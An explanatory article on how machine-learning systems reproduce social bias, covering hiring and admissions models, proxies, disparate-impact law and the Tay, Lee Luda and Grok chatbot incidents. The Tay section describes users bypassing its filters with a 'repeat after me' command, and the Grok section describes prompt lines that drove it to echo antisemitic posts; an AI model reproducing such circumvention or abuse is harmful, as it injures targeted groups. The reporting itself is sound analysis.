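# How machine-learning systems trained on human data reproduce and reinforce social bias

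## How machines learn from human records, and what "bias" means

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. When the examples are things people have written, chosen or scored, the rules can reflect those people's prejudices as well as their knowledge. This is usually called algorithmic bias, and researchers have found it in chatbots, search engines, hiring software and school grading.

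The word "bias" covers very different cases. In March 2016 Microsoft released an experimental chatbot, Tay, which was soon repeating racist abuse on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's head of research apologised two days after the launch. In the same decade, some American school districts rated teachers with a statistical formula, and teachers received failing scores that nobody at their school could explain. Tay's messages were openly prejudiced, but a teacher's score might involve no prejudice. The problem might instead be chance, or a company that keeps its formula secret, and neither has the same remedy as prejudice.

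### Learning from examples

Most systems that make decisions about people come from supervised learning. The developer collects past cases, and these are the training data. Each case has inputs (an applicant's grades, say, and years of experience) and a label, which is the answer the system should learn to give (hired or rejected). A training program then searches a large family of possible rules for the one whose answers differ least from the labels. In symbols, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$ for $n$ past cases, it looks for the rule $f$ that minimises

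$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $L$ is a penalty for a wrong answer. "Wrong" here means only "different from the label". Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label was fair, or even correct.

Suppose a firm has records of 200 past applicants, 100 men and 100 women, all of whom could have done the job well, though the firm has no way of knowing this. Its managers hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. If the only input is the applicant's sex, there are four possible rules, and the training program counts how often each one differs from the managers' decisions.

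| Rule | Disagreements over men | Disagreements over women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Hire no one | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Hire men only | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Hire women only | 60 | 70 | 130 |

"Hire men only" scores best. It also treats women worse than the managers did. They hired three women in ten, and a firm that followed the rule would hire none. This happens because the rule has to answer yes or no. A rule that outputs a probability, with squared error as its penalty, would give 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, which are the managers' own rates. "Hire everyone", the only rule that is right about all 200 people, comes third out of four.

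A developer who checked the system in the usual way, against past decisions held back from training, would expect the same ranking. Barocas (2019) explains in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that when the examples are tainted, the old decisions serve as the ground truth, so a model that copies them looks good. Repairing the labels is hard because the firm's records do not contain what an unprejudiced manager would have decided or how a rejected woman would have done in the job.

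A model can learn from raw text without separate labels because the text already contains the answers. The training program hides the next word of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come there, and the program adjusts the model to make the actual word more probable. A system that learns this way is called a language model. Take the sentence "The nurse said that ___ was tired." If "she" fills the gap in nine out of ten such sentences, training pushes the model toward giving "she" a probability of 0.9. A word embedding, an older and simpler product of the same idea, represents a word as a list of numbers derived from the words that tend to appear near it.

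The model learns the fact that nurses work in hospitals and the stereotype that nurses are women in the same way, from patterns in which words appear together. The training procedure has no general way to separate facts worth keeping from stereotypes worth dropping, because the difference is a social and moral judgement that somebody has to add from outside. Chatbot developers try to add it through preference training, in which people judge which of several answers is better. These judgements are also human records, and further training uses them to push the model towards the preferred answers.

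### What the word means

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average, and the bias is $E[\hat{\theta}] - \theta$, the average estimate minus the true value. The term implies no moral judgment. An examiner who marks every essay five points too low is biased in this sense, even though the error affects every pupil equally. An examiner whose marks are five points too high or too low depending on the hour makes random errors, which cancel out over many essays but still leave each pupil with the wrong mark. Most people outside statistics use "bias" to mean unfair treatment, as when an examiner takes five points off only the essays with foreign names on them.

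A model can reproduce prejudice without having any statistical bias. In the hiring example, the rule that outputs 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women is statistically unbiased as a forecast of the managers' decisions. As an estimate of who can do the job, it is biased downward by 0.4 for men and 0.7 for women, because the true value for everyone is 1. Calling a model unbiased therefore means very little unless one knows what the model is supposed to estimate.

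Stoyanovich, in *Responsible Data Science*, quotes a 2018 paper by Mitchell, Potash and Barocas, who argue that a crime prediction can be free of statistical bias but still have societal bias, because crime rates themselves reflect injustice, including in how the law defines crime. Their diagram puts past injustice between the world as it should be and the world as it is, and unrepresentative samples and measurement errors between the world as it is and the data. Better sampling and measurement make the data more accurate, but they don't correct an injustice that the data already describe accurately. Stoyanovich adds that designers may therefore sometimes choose to introduce statistical bias to correct for societal bias.

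Societal bias itself takes several forms. A stereotyped association is a link between a group and a trait, such as women and nursing, and a model can contain one even if nobody uses the model to make decisions. Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes concern what happens to people. Associations are often easier to measure than outcomes, but showing that they lead to unequal outcomes requires separate evidence.

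### Unequal treatment and unequal results

American courts have two doctrines for discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Judges usually ask whether the employer would have acted differently if only that trait had been different. Disparate impact requires no intent. It occurs when an employer applies the same neutral rule to everyone and the rule excludes a much larger share of one group than of another. Barocas describes the legal wrong as unjustified and avoidable.

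The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The company had introduced its aptitude tests on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, according to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter. The lower courts still found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

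In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Act. A worker bringing such a claim must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal results.

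A policy of hiring only men would be the crudest form of disparate treatment, and few firms would try it. More likely, a model that never receives the applicant's sex would produce much the same result from other inputs, without anyone at the firm intending it. The doctrine of disparate impact fits this case, so the US government's turn against the usual reading of that doctrine matters a good deal.

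*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines violate the Constitution. It argues that they make employers liable for unequal effects alone and so pressure them to take race into account. The best evidence for that pressure is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel reads disparate impact only as a way to catch hidden intent to discriminate, and says an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department's summary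 lists aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices that would pass.

Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the claim that disparate-impact law forces employers to favour one group over another. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she answers that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer may keep any job-related requirement if there is no less discriminatory alternative. She also considers the doctrine useful in AI hiring because it is one of the few legal incentives for employers to check that a screening tool measures what the job requires.

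*Ricci* shows that employers have a real incentive to balance results by race, and that courts can punish those who give in to it. The two sides disagree about the purpose of the doctrine. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* gives two purposes: exposing well-concealed intent and reducing inequalities left by past injustice. For a learned rule, the choice between them largely determines liability, because a model has no intent to expose, and one fitted to a firm's own past decisions will usually have some plausible connection with the job. If only hidden intent counts, prejudice that a model absorbs from old data without anyone wishing it would mostly escape liability.

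The opinion does not change Title VII, and private and state-law claims are still available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The guidelines, in force since 1978, are at more immediate risk because a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

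### Portrayal and allocation

In a 2017 lecture, the researcher Kate Crawford distinguished two kinds of harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as a job, a grade or a loan. Employment law addresses this kind of harm in hiring. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that demeans it or reinforces a stereotype about it. Tay's tweets did this kind of harm, although they denied nobody a job.

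Amazon's free same-day delivery is a mild example of unequal allocation. In 2016 Bloomberg reporters found that in many American cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live at an address that qualified. Amazon said it chose areas by cost and efficiency, and that race played no explicit part. Anyone with a map and census figures could measure the difference. Representational harm is slower and much harder to measure. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men doesn't deprive any particular woman of anything, and any effect on people's idea of a chief executive builds up over years, alongside many other influences.

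A single association can do both kinds of harm. A model that links women with nursing gives a stereotyped picture when asked for a story about a hospital. If an employer uses the same model to rank candidates for a surgeon's job, the link may keep a woman from getting it.

### Stated attitudes and indirect tests

Tay's abuse was overt bias, which appears when a group is named or openly discussed. Covert bias is unequal treatment or association in a system that looks fair under open questioning. Indirect cues, such as a name or a dialect, may trigger it, or it may show up only in an indirect test. The distinction comes from psychology. People surveyed about race often give the answer they think is respectable, and may well believe it, so psychologists looked for measures that do not depend on what people are willing or able to report.

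The best-known measure of implicit associations is the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. A person sorts words from four categories as fast as possible, using two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share the left key, while insects and unpleasant words share the right. In another, insects share a key with pleasant words. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words, and the difference in speed is the test's measure of the strength of the association. The standard score divides the difference in average time by the spread of that person's times, so that slow sorters don't get high scores just for being slow. The same procedure measures a racial association when black and white faces replace the insects and flowers. Many white Americans who report no racial preference are faster when white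 faces share a key with pleasant words.

The difference in reaction times is fairly well established, but how well it predicts behaviour is disputed. In 2009 Greenwald and three colleagues pooled the existing studies and found an average correlation of 0.236 between scores on tests about black and white people and measures of judgement or behaviour. Frederick Oswald and colleagues did a similar analysis in 2013, found a correlation of 0.148, and concluded that the test predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires did. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behaviour associated with the score, which is under 6 per cent on the first estimate and about 2 per cent on the second. The estimates differ mostly because the teams included different findings. Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied in 2015 that even correlations this small matter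 when the effects reach very many people, or the same person repeatedly.

That reply is reasonable for populations, but it does not justify using the test to judge individuals. People's scores at two sittings correlate at only about 0.5. Critics also point out that fast sorting may reflect familiarity with a stereotype rather than belief in it. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 experiments and found that procedures which changed scores on indirect measures did not produce matching changes in behaviour.

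Computer scientists have since borrowed the method, using distances between word embeddings in place of reaction times, and the critics' point about familiarity applies to their version too. A model that associates women with nursing may only be reflecting what people write. The association does not show whether the model would mark down a woman who applies to be a surgeon, but researchers can test this much more easily in a machine than in a person, because they can submit the same application a thousand times and change only the name.

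## How prejudice gets from data into a decision rule

In the hiring example, prejudice entered the rule through the labels, because the managers' decisions served as the correct answers. It can also enter when a developer picks the wrong thing to predict, when the training data contain too few members of a group, or when a seemingly neutral input acts as a proxy for race or sex. The model may then exaggerate any skew it has learned. The most popular remedy, deleting the protected characteristic from the data, works in only some of these cases.

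### Labels that record prejudice

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wanted to automate this first screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to mimic them, hoping to save time and make the selection more consistent. He wrote the rules himself instead of using a training algorithm, but he revised the program as such an algorithm would, until its results matched those of the human selectors.

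In 1979 the school had both the program and the selectors grade its applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent between the two sets of grades. IEEE Spectrum describes the figure as the share of cases in which they agreed, which is a different statistic. The school took the match as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

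The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and the program could add 15 points for a non-European name and added an average of three for being a woman. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls discovering this in late 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked an administrator who was processing forms to change the race and sex on one application. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which earned an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it "used to be worse."

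Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview because of their race or sex. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988).

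Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias beyond what the selectors already had. As in the hiring example, comparing the program's decisions with those of the people it copied could not reveal this bias, and an unprejudiced program would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

The bias was not visible in the make-up of the student body either. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that 37 per cent of the non-white entrants had come through clearing, the late round that fills leftover places after exam results are out, compared with 11 per cent of the white entrants. Some applicants whom the program had marked down apparently got in later on their grades.

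### A badly chosen target

Labels can be accurate and still lead to discrimination if they measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial software to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product, whose inputs excluded race. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a gap that the researchers trace to unequal access to care and to patients' dealings with the health system. The cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both races, but at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average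 and white patients 3.8. In a simulation that closed this gap in health, the Black share of those enrolled rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In the manufacturer's national data, changing the label from cost to an index of health and cost, with race still excluded, cut the excess illness of Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

The usual accuracy check misses this kind of fault because the forecasts match the recorded costs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call it harder to detect than other sources of bias. To find it, an investigator has to compare the scores with something the model was not predicting, such as blood pressure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a measure that compares several possible labels on a small sample balanced by race.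 In a rerun of the health-cost problem, 1,024 patients, or 3 per cent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. Someone still has to think of a better label and collect the data for it. Lacking one, developers of hiring software predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can carry the prejudices of the people who made them.

### Too few examples of a group

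A model can serve a group badly because the training data contain few of its members, even when the labels are accurate and the target is sensible. Training minimises the average penalty over all cases, so a group that makes up a tenth of the cases gets a tenth of the weight. Suppose a model is right about 98 per cent of the majority and 68 per cent of that minority. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 per cent, and a developer who checked only that figure would not see the gap between the groups.

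*Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a literature review, reports that image-reading models in dermatology and radiology sometimes do worse on darker skin and under-represented groups, even when their overall accuracy looks high. The review also mentions that hospitals order some laboratory tests unequally across racial groups, and the missing measurements can bias models trained on the results. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) attribute face-detection software's poor performance on black faces to training data drawn largely from white people, but they infer this from the failure and do not report what the data contained.

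The obvious remedy here is to collect more data from the neglected group. That would not have helped at St George's, because ten times as many old decisions would only have let Franglen copy the same prejudice more exactly.

### Proxies

A proxy is a measured feature that stands in for something else, as a postcode can stand in for race. Training gives weight to any input that helps reproduce the labels. If past selectors disfavoured women, an input that correlates with an applicant's sex will help reproduce their decisions, even if the data doesn't include sex.

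To automate recruitment, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with people familiar with the project. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' resumes, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down resumes that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

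Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but many others among the 50,000 terms could still indicate an applicant's sex. Suppose 25 of them each do so correctly only 60 per cent of the time. If these hints are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 85 per cent of the time. Real hints overlap, so the gain is smaller, but deleting a few obvious words still leaves most of the information in place. A model that has already learned from general text which words go with which sex may infer an applicant's sex even more easily.

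The Amazon case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin relied on anonymous sources and did not report how large the penalty was. It is also unclear whether the models copied biased hiring decisions or merely learned patterns in resumes that came mostly from men. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

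### A worked example

An example shows how much of an old prejudice can pass through a proxy. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The groups are equally able, and in each, a fifth of the applicants get each score from 1 to 5 on an entrance test. Past selectors admitted members of A who scored at least 3 but required at least 4 from members of B, so they admitted 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. At every score, 80 per cent of A live in the north of the city and 80 per cent of B live in the south, so where applicants live is unrelated to their ability.

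A developer now trains a yes-or-no model on the old decisions, using the test score and the part of the city but not the group. For each combination of the two inputs, the best prediction is whatever the selectors did more often. The selectors rejected everyone who scored 1 or 2 and admitted everyone who scored 4 or 5, so only a score of 3 is in doubt. At that score, they admitted all 120 members of A and rejected all 80 members of B.

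- In the north live 96 of those 120 members of A and 16 of the 80 members of B. The selectors admitted 96 out of 112, so the model admits everyone with a 3.
- In the south live the other 24 members of A and 64 members of B. The selectors admitted 24 out of 88, so the model rejects everyone with a 3.

The model therefore admits 240 + 96 = 336 members of A, which is 56 per cent, and 160 + 16 = 176 members of B, which is 44 per cent. The table compares this model with others trained on different inputs. The selection-rate ratio is B's admission rate divided by A's.

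| Inputs | A admitted | B admitted | Selection-rate ratio | Agreement with old decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Score and part of city | 56% | 44% | 0.79 | 96% |
| Score only | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 92% |

Deleting group membership from the data reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. The 24 members of A who scored 3 and live in the south now lose their places, while 16 members of B gain one. The score-only model, which treats equally able people equally, again agrees least with the old decisions.

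The result depends on how closely the proxy follows the group. If a share $q$ of each group lives in its own part of the city, and $q$ is above 0.6, the gap in percentage points is

$$20(2q-1)$$

which gives 12 at $q = 0.8$, 18 at $q = 0.95$ and the full 20 at $q = 1$. When $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, most applicants with a 3 got in on both sides of the city, so the model admits them all and the gap disappears. A model that ranked applicants by their probability of admission would still put the northerners first.

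### When deleting the protected characteristic works

Computer scientists call deleting protected attributes, such as race or sex, from a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this as generally insufficient because other features, such as location, can still carry the deleted information.

Removing protected characteristics helps when the remaining inputs reveal little about group membership, as in the last row of the table. It would also have helped at St George's, where Franglen could have deleted the separate penalties for race and sex from the hand-written program. Refitting the program to the selectors' old grades afterwards would have been riskier, because other details on the form might have acted as proxies for race and sex. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found that removing protected characteristics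 worked better than explicit fairness rules on synthetic loan data, but it warns that real data may contain stronger proxies.

A developer can go further and remove every feature that correlates strongly with the group, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls suppression. In the college example, this removes no useful information because the address is irrelevant to ability. But real proxies are often relevant to the prediction. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole model that uses a prisoner's number of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. So many features are like this that a developer may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased data.

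Deleting a protected attribute such as race from the data does not reduce bias when the remaining features identify the group almost perfectly, or when the bias comes from the outcome the model is trained to predict. The health-care software was biased even though it already excluded race.

Deleting group membership from a model's inputs makes matters worse when another input predicts different outcomes for different groups. Suppose pupils from poorly funded schools do ten points better at university than their school grades predict, while everyone else does exactly as predicted. If these pupils make up a fifth of the applicants at every grade, a model given the type of school can predict correctly for every applicant. Without it, the best the model can do is add two points to everyone's prediction, which underrates the disadvantaged pupils by eight. The same arithmetic applies if the deleted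 input is race or sex, although an American employer who restored either would risk a disparate-treatment claim.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, studied a more thorough kind of deletion. Between its inputs and its answer a model computes intermediate numbers, and some developers train it so that these numbers have the same distribution in every group. The model must then say yes equally often in each group. This causes errors if the true rates differ. With true rates $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ and error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$,

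$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

because each group's error rate is at least the distance between its true rate and the model's single rate of saying yes. If a disease affects 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

On Adult, a standard dataset about incomes, this treatment widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. The probability that the model would rank a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Parikh and colleagues also tried matching the groups separately among people with the same actual outcome. This narrowed the gap on Adult to 0.08 but widened it on a dataset about crime from 0.20 to 0.28.

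The objection to equal rates depends on whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted. In the college example, the selectors admitted 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, so by the formula, any rule with equal admission rates must have error rates that add up to at least 20 points. The score-only rule meets that minimum, with no errors on A and 20 per cent on B, but those errors are admissions of the 80 people whom the selectors rejected unfairly. A model should keep the difference in breast-cancer rates between women and men, but not a difference that prejudiced selectors created. The formula is the same in both cases, so somebody has to know where the difference came from.

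Deleting the characteristic from the records, and not only from the model's inputs, also prevents anyone from checking the results by group. British medical schools could count their minority students but not their minority applicants. The Commission for Racial Equality therefore recommended adding a question about race to the application form. Lowry and Macpherson called it ironic that protecting minority applicants required identifying them. The national admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990, according to Younge.

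### Models that exaggerate a skew

In the earlier hiring example, the managers selected three women in ten, and the rule that best matched their decisions selected none. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured a similar effect in software that labels photographs. They used about 60,000 pictures of people doing 212 activities, each labelled with the activity and who was doing it. For every activity, they calculated the share of men and women in the training pictures and in the model's labels for new pictures. Bias amplification is the increase between the two in the share of whichever sex was already the majority.

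Women were 67 per cent of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the model's labels. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40 to 12 per cent. The model amplified imbalances by much less on average, 5.0 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Amplification was stronger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70 per cent of the people shown. In a second dataset, which covered 66 kinds of object pictured with men or women, the average was 3.6 points.

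A model could arrive at the cooking figure just by guessing the more likely answer when a picture is unclear. If it cannot determine the cook's sex in half the pictures and answers "woman" each time, and is right about the other half, it will label 0.5 × 67 + 50 = 83.5 per cent of the cooks as women. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they note that such models use correlations to make judgements that the picture itself does little to support.

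Deleting sex from the inputs does not help here, because the model has to predict sex as part of its answer. The researchers instead adjusted the model's answers over the whole set of test pictures, aiming to keep each sex's share of an activity within five percentage points of its share in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5 per cent for activities and 47.5 per cent for objects, and accuracy barely changed. For cooking, the correction raised men's share from 16 to 20 per cent, still well below the 33 per cent in the training pictures. Even a perfect correction would have raised it only to 33 per cent, because the method aims to match the training data and does not correct the skew in that data.

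## Chatbots that became openly racist

The admissions program at St George's and the health-care software produced only scores, so their bias was discovered only after someone investigated. A chatbot produces sentences, and its bias can be obvious to anyone who reads them. Microsoft's Tay in 2016, the South Korean bot Lee Luda in 2021, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025 all became notorious for overt bias. Abusive language got into each one in a different way, so a fix for one would not necessarily have worked for the others.

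### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe, as an experiment in casual conversation aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24. According to the project's description, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, Tay's material came mainly from anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and the rest came from a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft's publicity promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but the company had not disclosed which AI techniques it used, as Fortune (2016) noted on launch day.

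Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructed the day from tweets and message-board posts. At 11 am a thread about Tay opened on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum whose users enjoy provoking people. They spent hours trying to provoke the bot, more or less at random and with little effect. At about 4.50 pm a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan.

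Users could get around Tay's protections by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that the bot had filters for vulgarity. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user told it to repeat the remark, and it did. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, which others abused by sending it a picture of Hitler.

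Microsoft took Tay offline shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after its launch. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, and Microsoft soon began deleting the worst. A week later the company accidentally put it back online during a test and had to take it down again.

### What Tay learned

Tay did not learn anything by repeating a sentence on command, so those tweets don't support the popular claim that Twitter taught it to be racist. Evidence of learning would be a phrase that one user supplied and Tay later used, unprompted, with another user. Exploring Possibility Space originally reported that repeated text had entered Tay's language system and could be reused, but its author looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. BuzzFeed News asserts that Tay absorbed the abuse, but many of its examples are uses of the repeat command. Harvard's *TayTweets with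 Trolls* (2017), a student essay, also says Tay learned the remarks from other users, but gives no evidence that it did.

Tay also gave at least one offensive reply that nobody had dictated. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes an ordinary conversation in which someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Tay also called feminism a cancer and, within the same 15 hours, declared that it loved feminism. The blog's guess about the Gervais reply is that Tay combined associated words in a stock sentence pattern, and would have answered a question about Christianity with something about Jesus in the same form. The associations could equally have come from the day's conversations or from the public data that Microsoft collected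 before the launch.

Microsoft's explanations leave the cause of Tay's inappropriate replies unclear. In an early statement quoted by The Verge, the company attributed them to Tay's learning. In another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In its formal apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it had overlooked, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

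The best evidence that Tay learned from its users came two years later, when Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research, discussed the internal review with Fortune. *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2018) reports that staff found nothing had limited the kind of data Tay would absorb and build on. That suggests Tay could learn from users, but it doesn't link any particular tweet to something Tay learned. Settling the matter would require Tay's code and conversation logs, which Microsoft has not published. Even the type of program is uncertain. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it a search engine and not AI at all.

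Chatbots can pick up abuse from their users. The blog quotes a developer whose bot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. He used his logs to trace the cause to a single vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and some months later it was less racist but still produced the occasional slur.

### Lee Luda's borrowed sentences

Far more is known about the chatbot Lee Luda, because a regulator investigated it. The Seoul company Scatter Lab gave it the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in under a month. The company withdrew it in January 2021 after complaints about racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

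South Korea's privacy commission found that Scatter Lab had built Lee Luda from private messages that people had submitted to two of its other apps. The messages came from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. The company trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people. It also built a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, from which the bot selected its replies.

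This makes the origin of the words much clearer than in Tay's case, but an offensive reply may not have begun as an offensive message. Suppose a woman once wrote "I can't stand them" about her noisy neighbours. If the program picks that sentence to answer a question about immigrants, the reply is racist, though the original was not. Deleting every message that contains a slur would not remove this one. A developer would have to check each message together with the question it answers, and 100 million messages allow a great many combinations.

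The commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight breaches of data-protection law. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the commission did not accept this as consent to build a chatbot. The fine was for using the messages without permission, not for the chatbot's prejudiced output.

### Grok's instructions

Grok answers users' questions publicly on X (formerly Twitter). Like most modern chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 pm Pacific time, xAI changed code that handles Grok's input and, in doing so, restored a set of discarded instructions. During the 16 hours they were live, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

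Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The company ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which caused the behaviour, and traced it to three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its usual values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

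None of the three lines mentions Jews or any other group, so the antisemitism had to come from somewhere else. Some of it came from the users whose posts Grok was imitating, and Musk said the bot had been too compliant with their prompts. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting. The most likely source of those is pretraining, a language model's initial training on enormous amounts of text. An expert quoted by PolitiFact said that Grok's training data included posts from X. xAI did not trace the replies to particular training texts, so attributing them to pretraining is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

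A simplified model shows how a few harmless-looking lines can have such an effect. A language model has learned many styles of writing, and the text in front of it makes some of them more probable than others. If $c$ is that text and $s$ a style, the chance of an abusive reply is

$$P(\text{abuse} \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(\text{abuse} \mid s)$$

Suppose a chatbot can reply in two styles. In the polite style, one reply in a million is abusive, and in the hostile style, one in five is. If ordinary instructions give the hostile style a probability of 1 in 100,000, about three replies in a million will be abusive. Instructions that raise this probability to 1 in 100 increase the number of abusive replies to about 2,000 in a million, without changing the model's knowledge.

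Outsiders have not been able to check xAI's account fully. Fortune (2025) reported a different change at about the same time, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Several experts blamed instructions of this kind. The programmer Simon Willison (Willison) pointed out that the line about political correctness that xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history. The operator's instructions are the cause in both explanations, but the specific instructions differ.

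### Later cases

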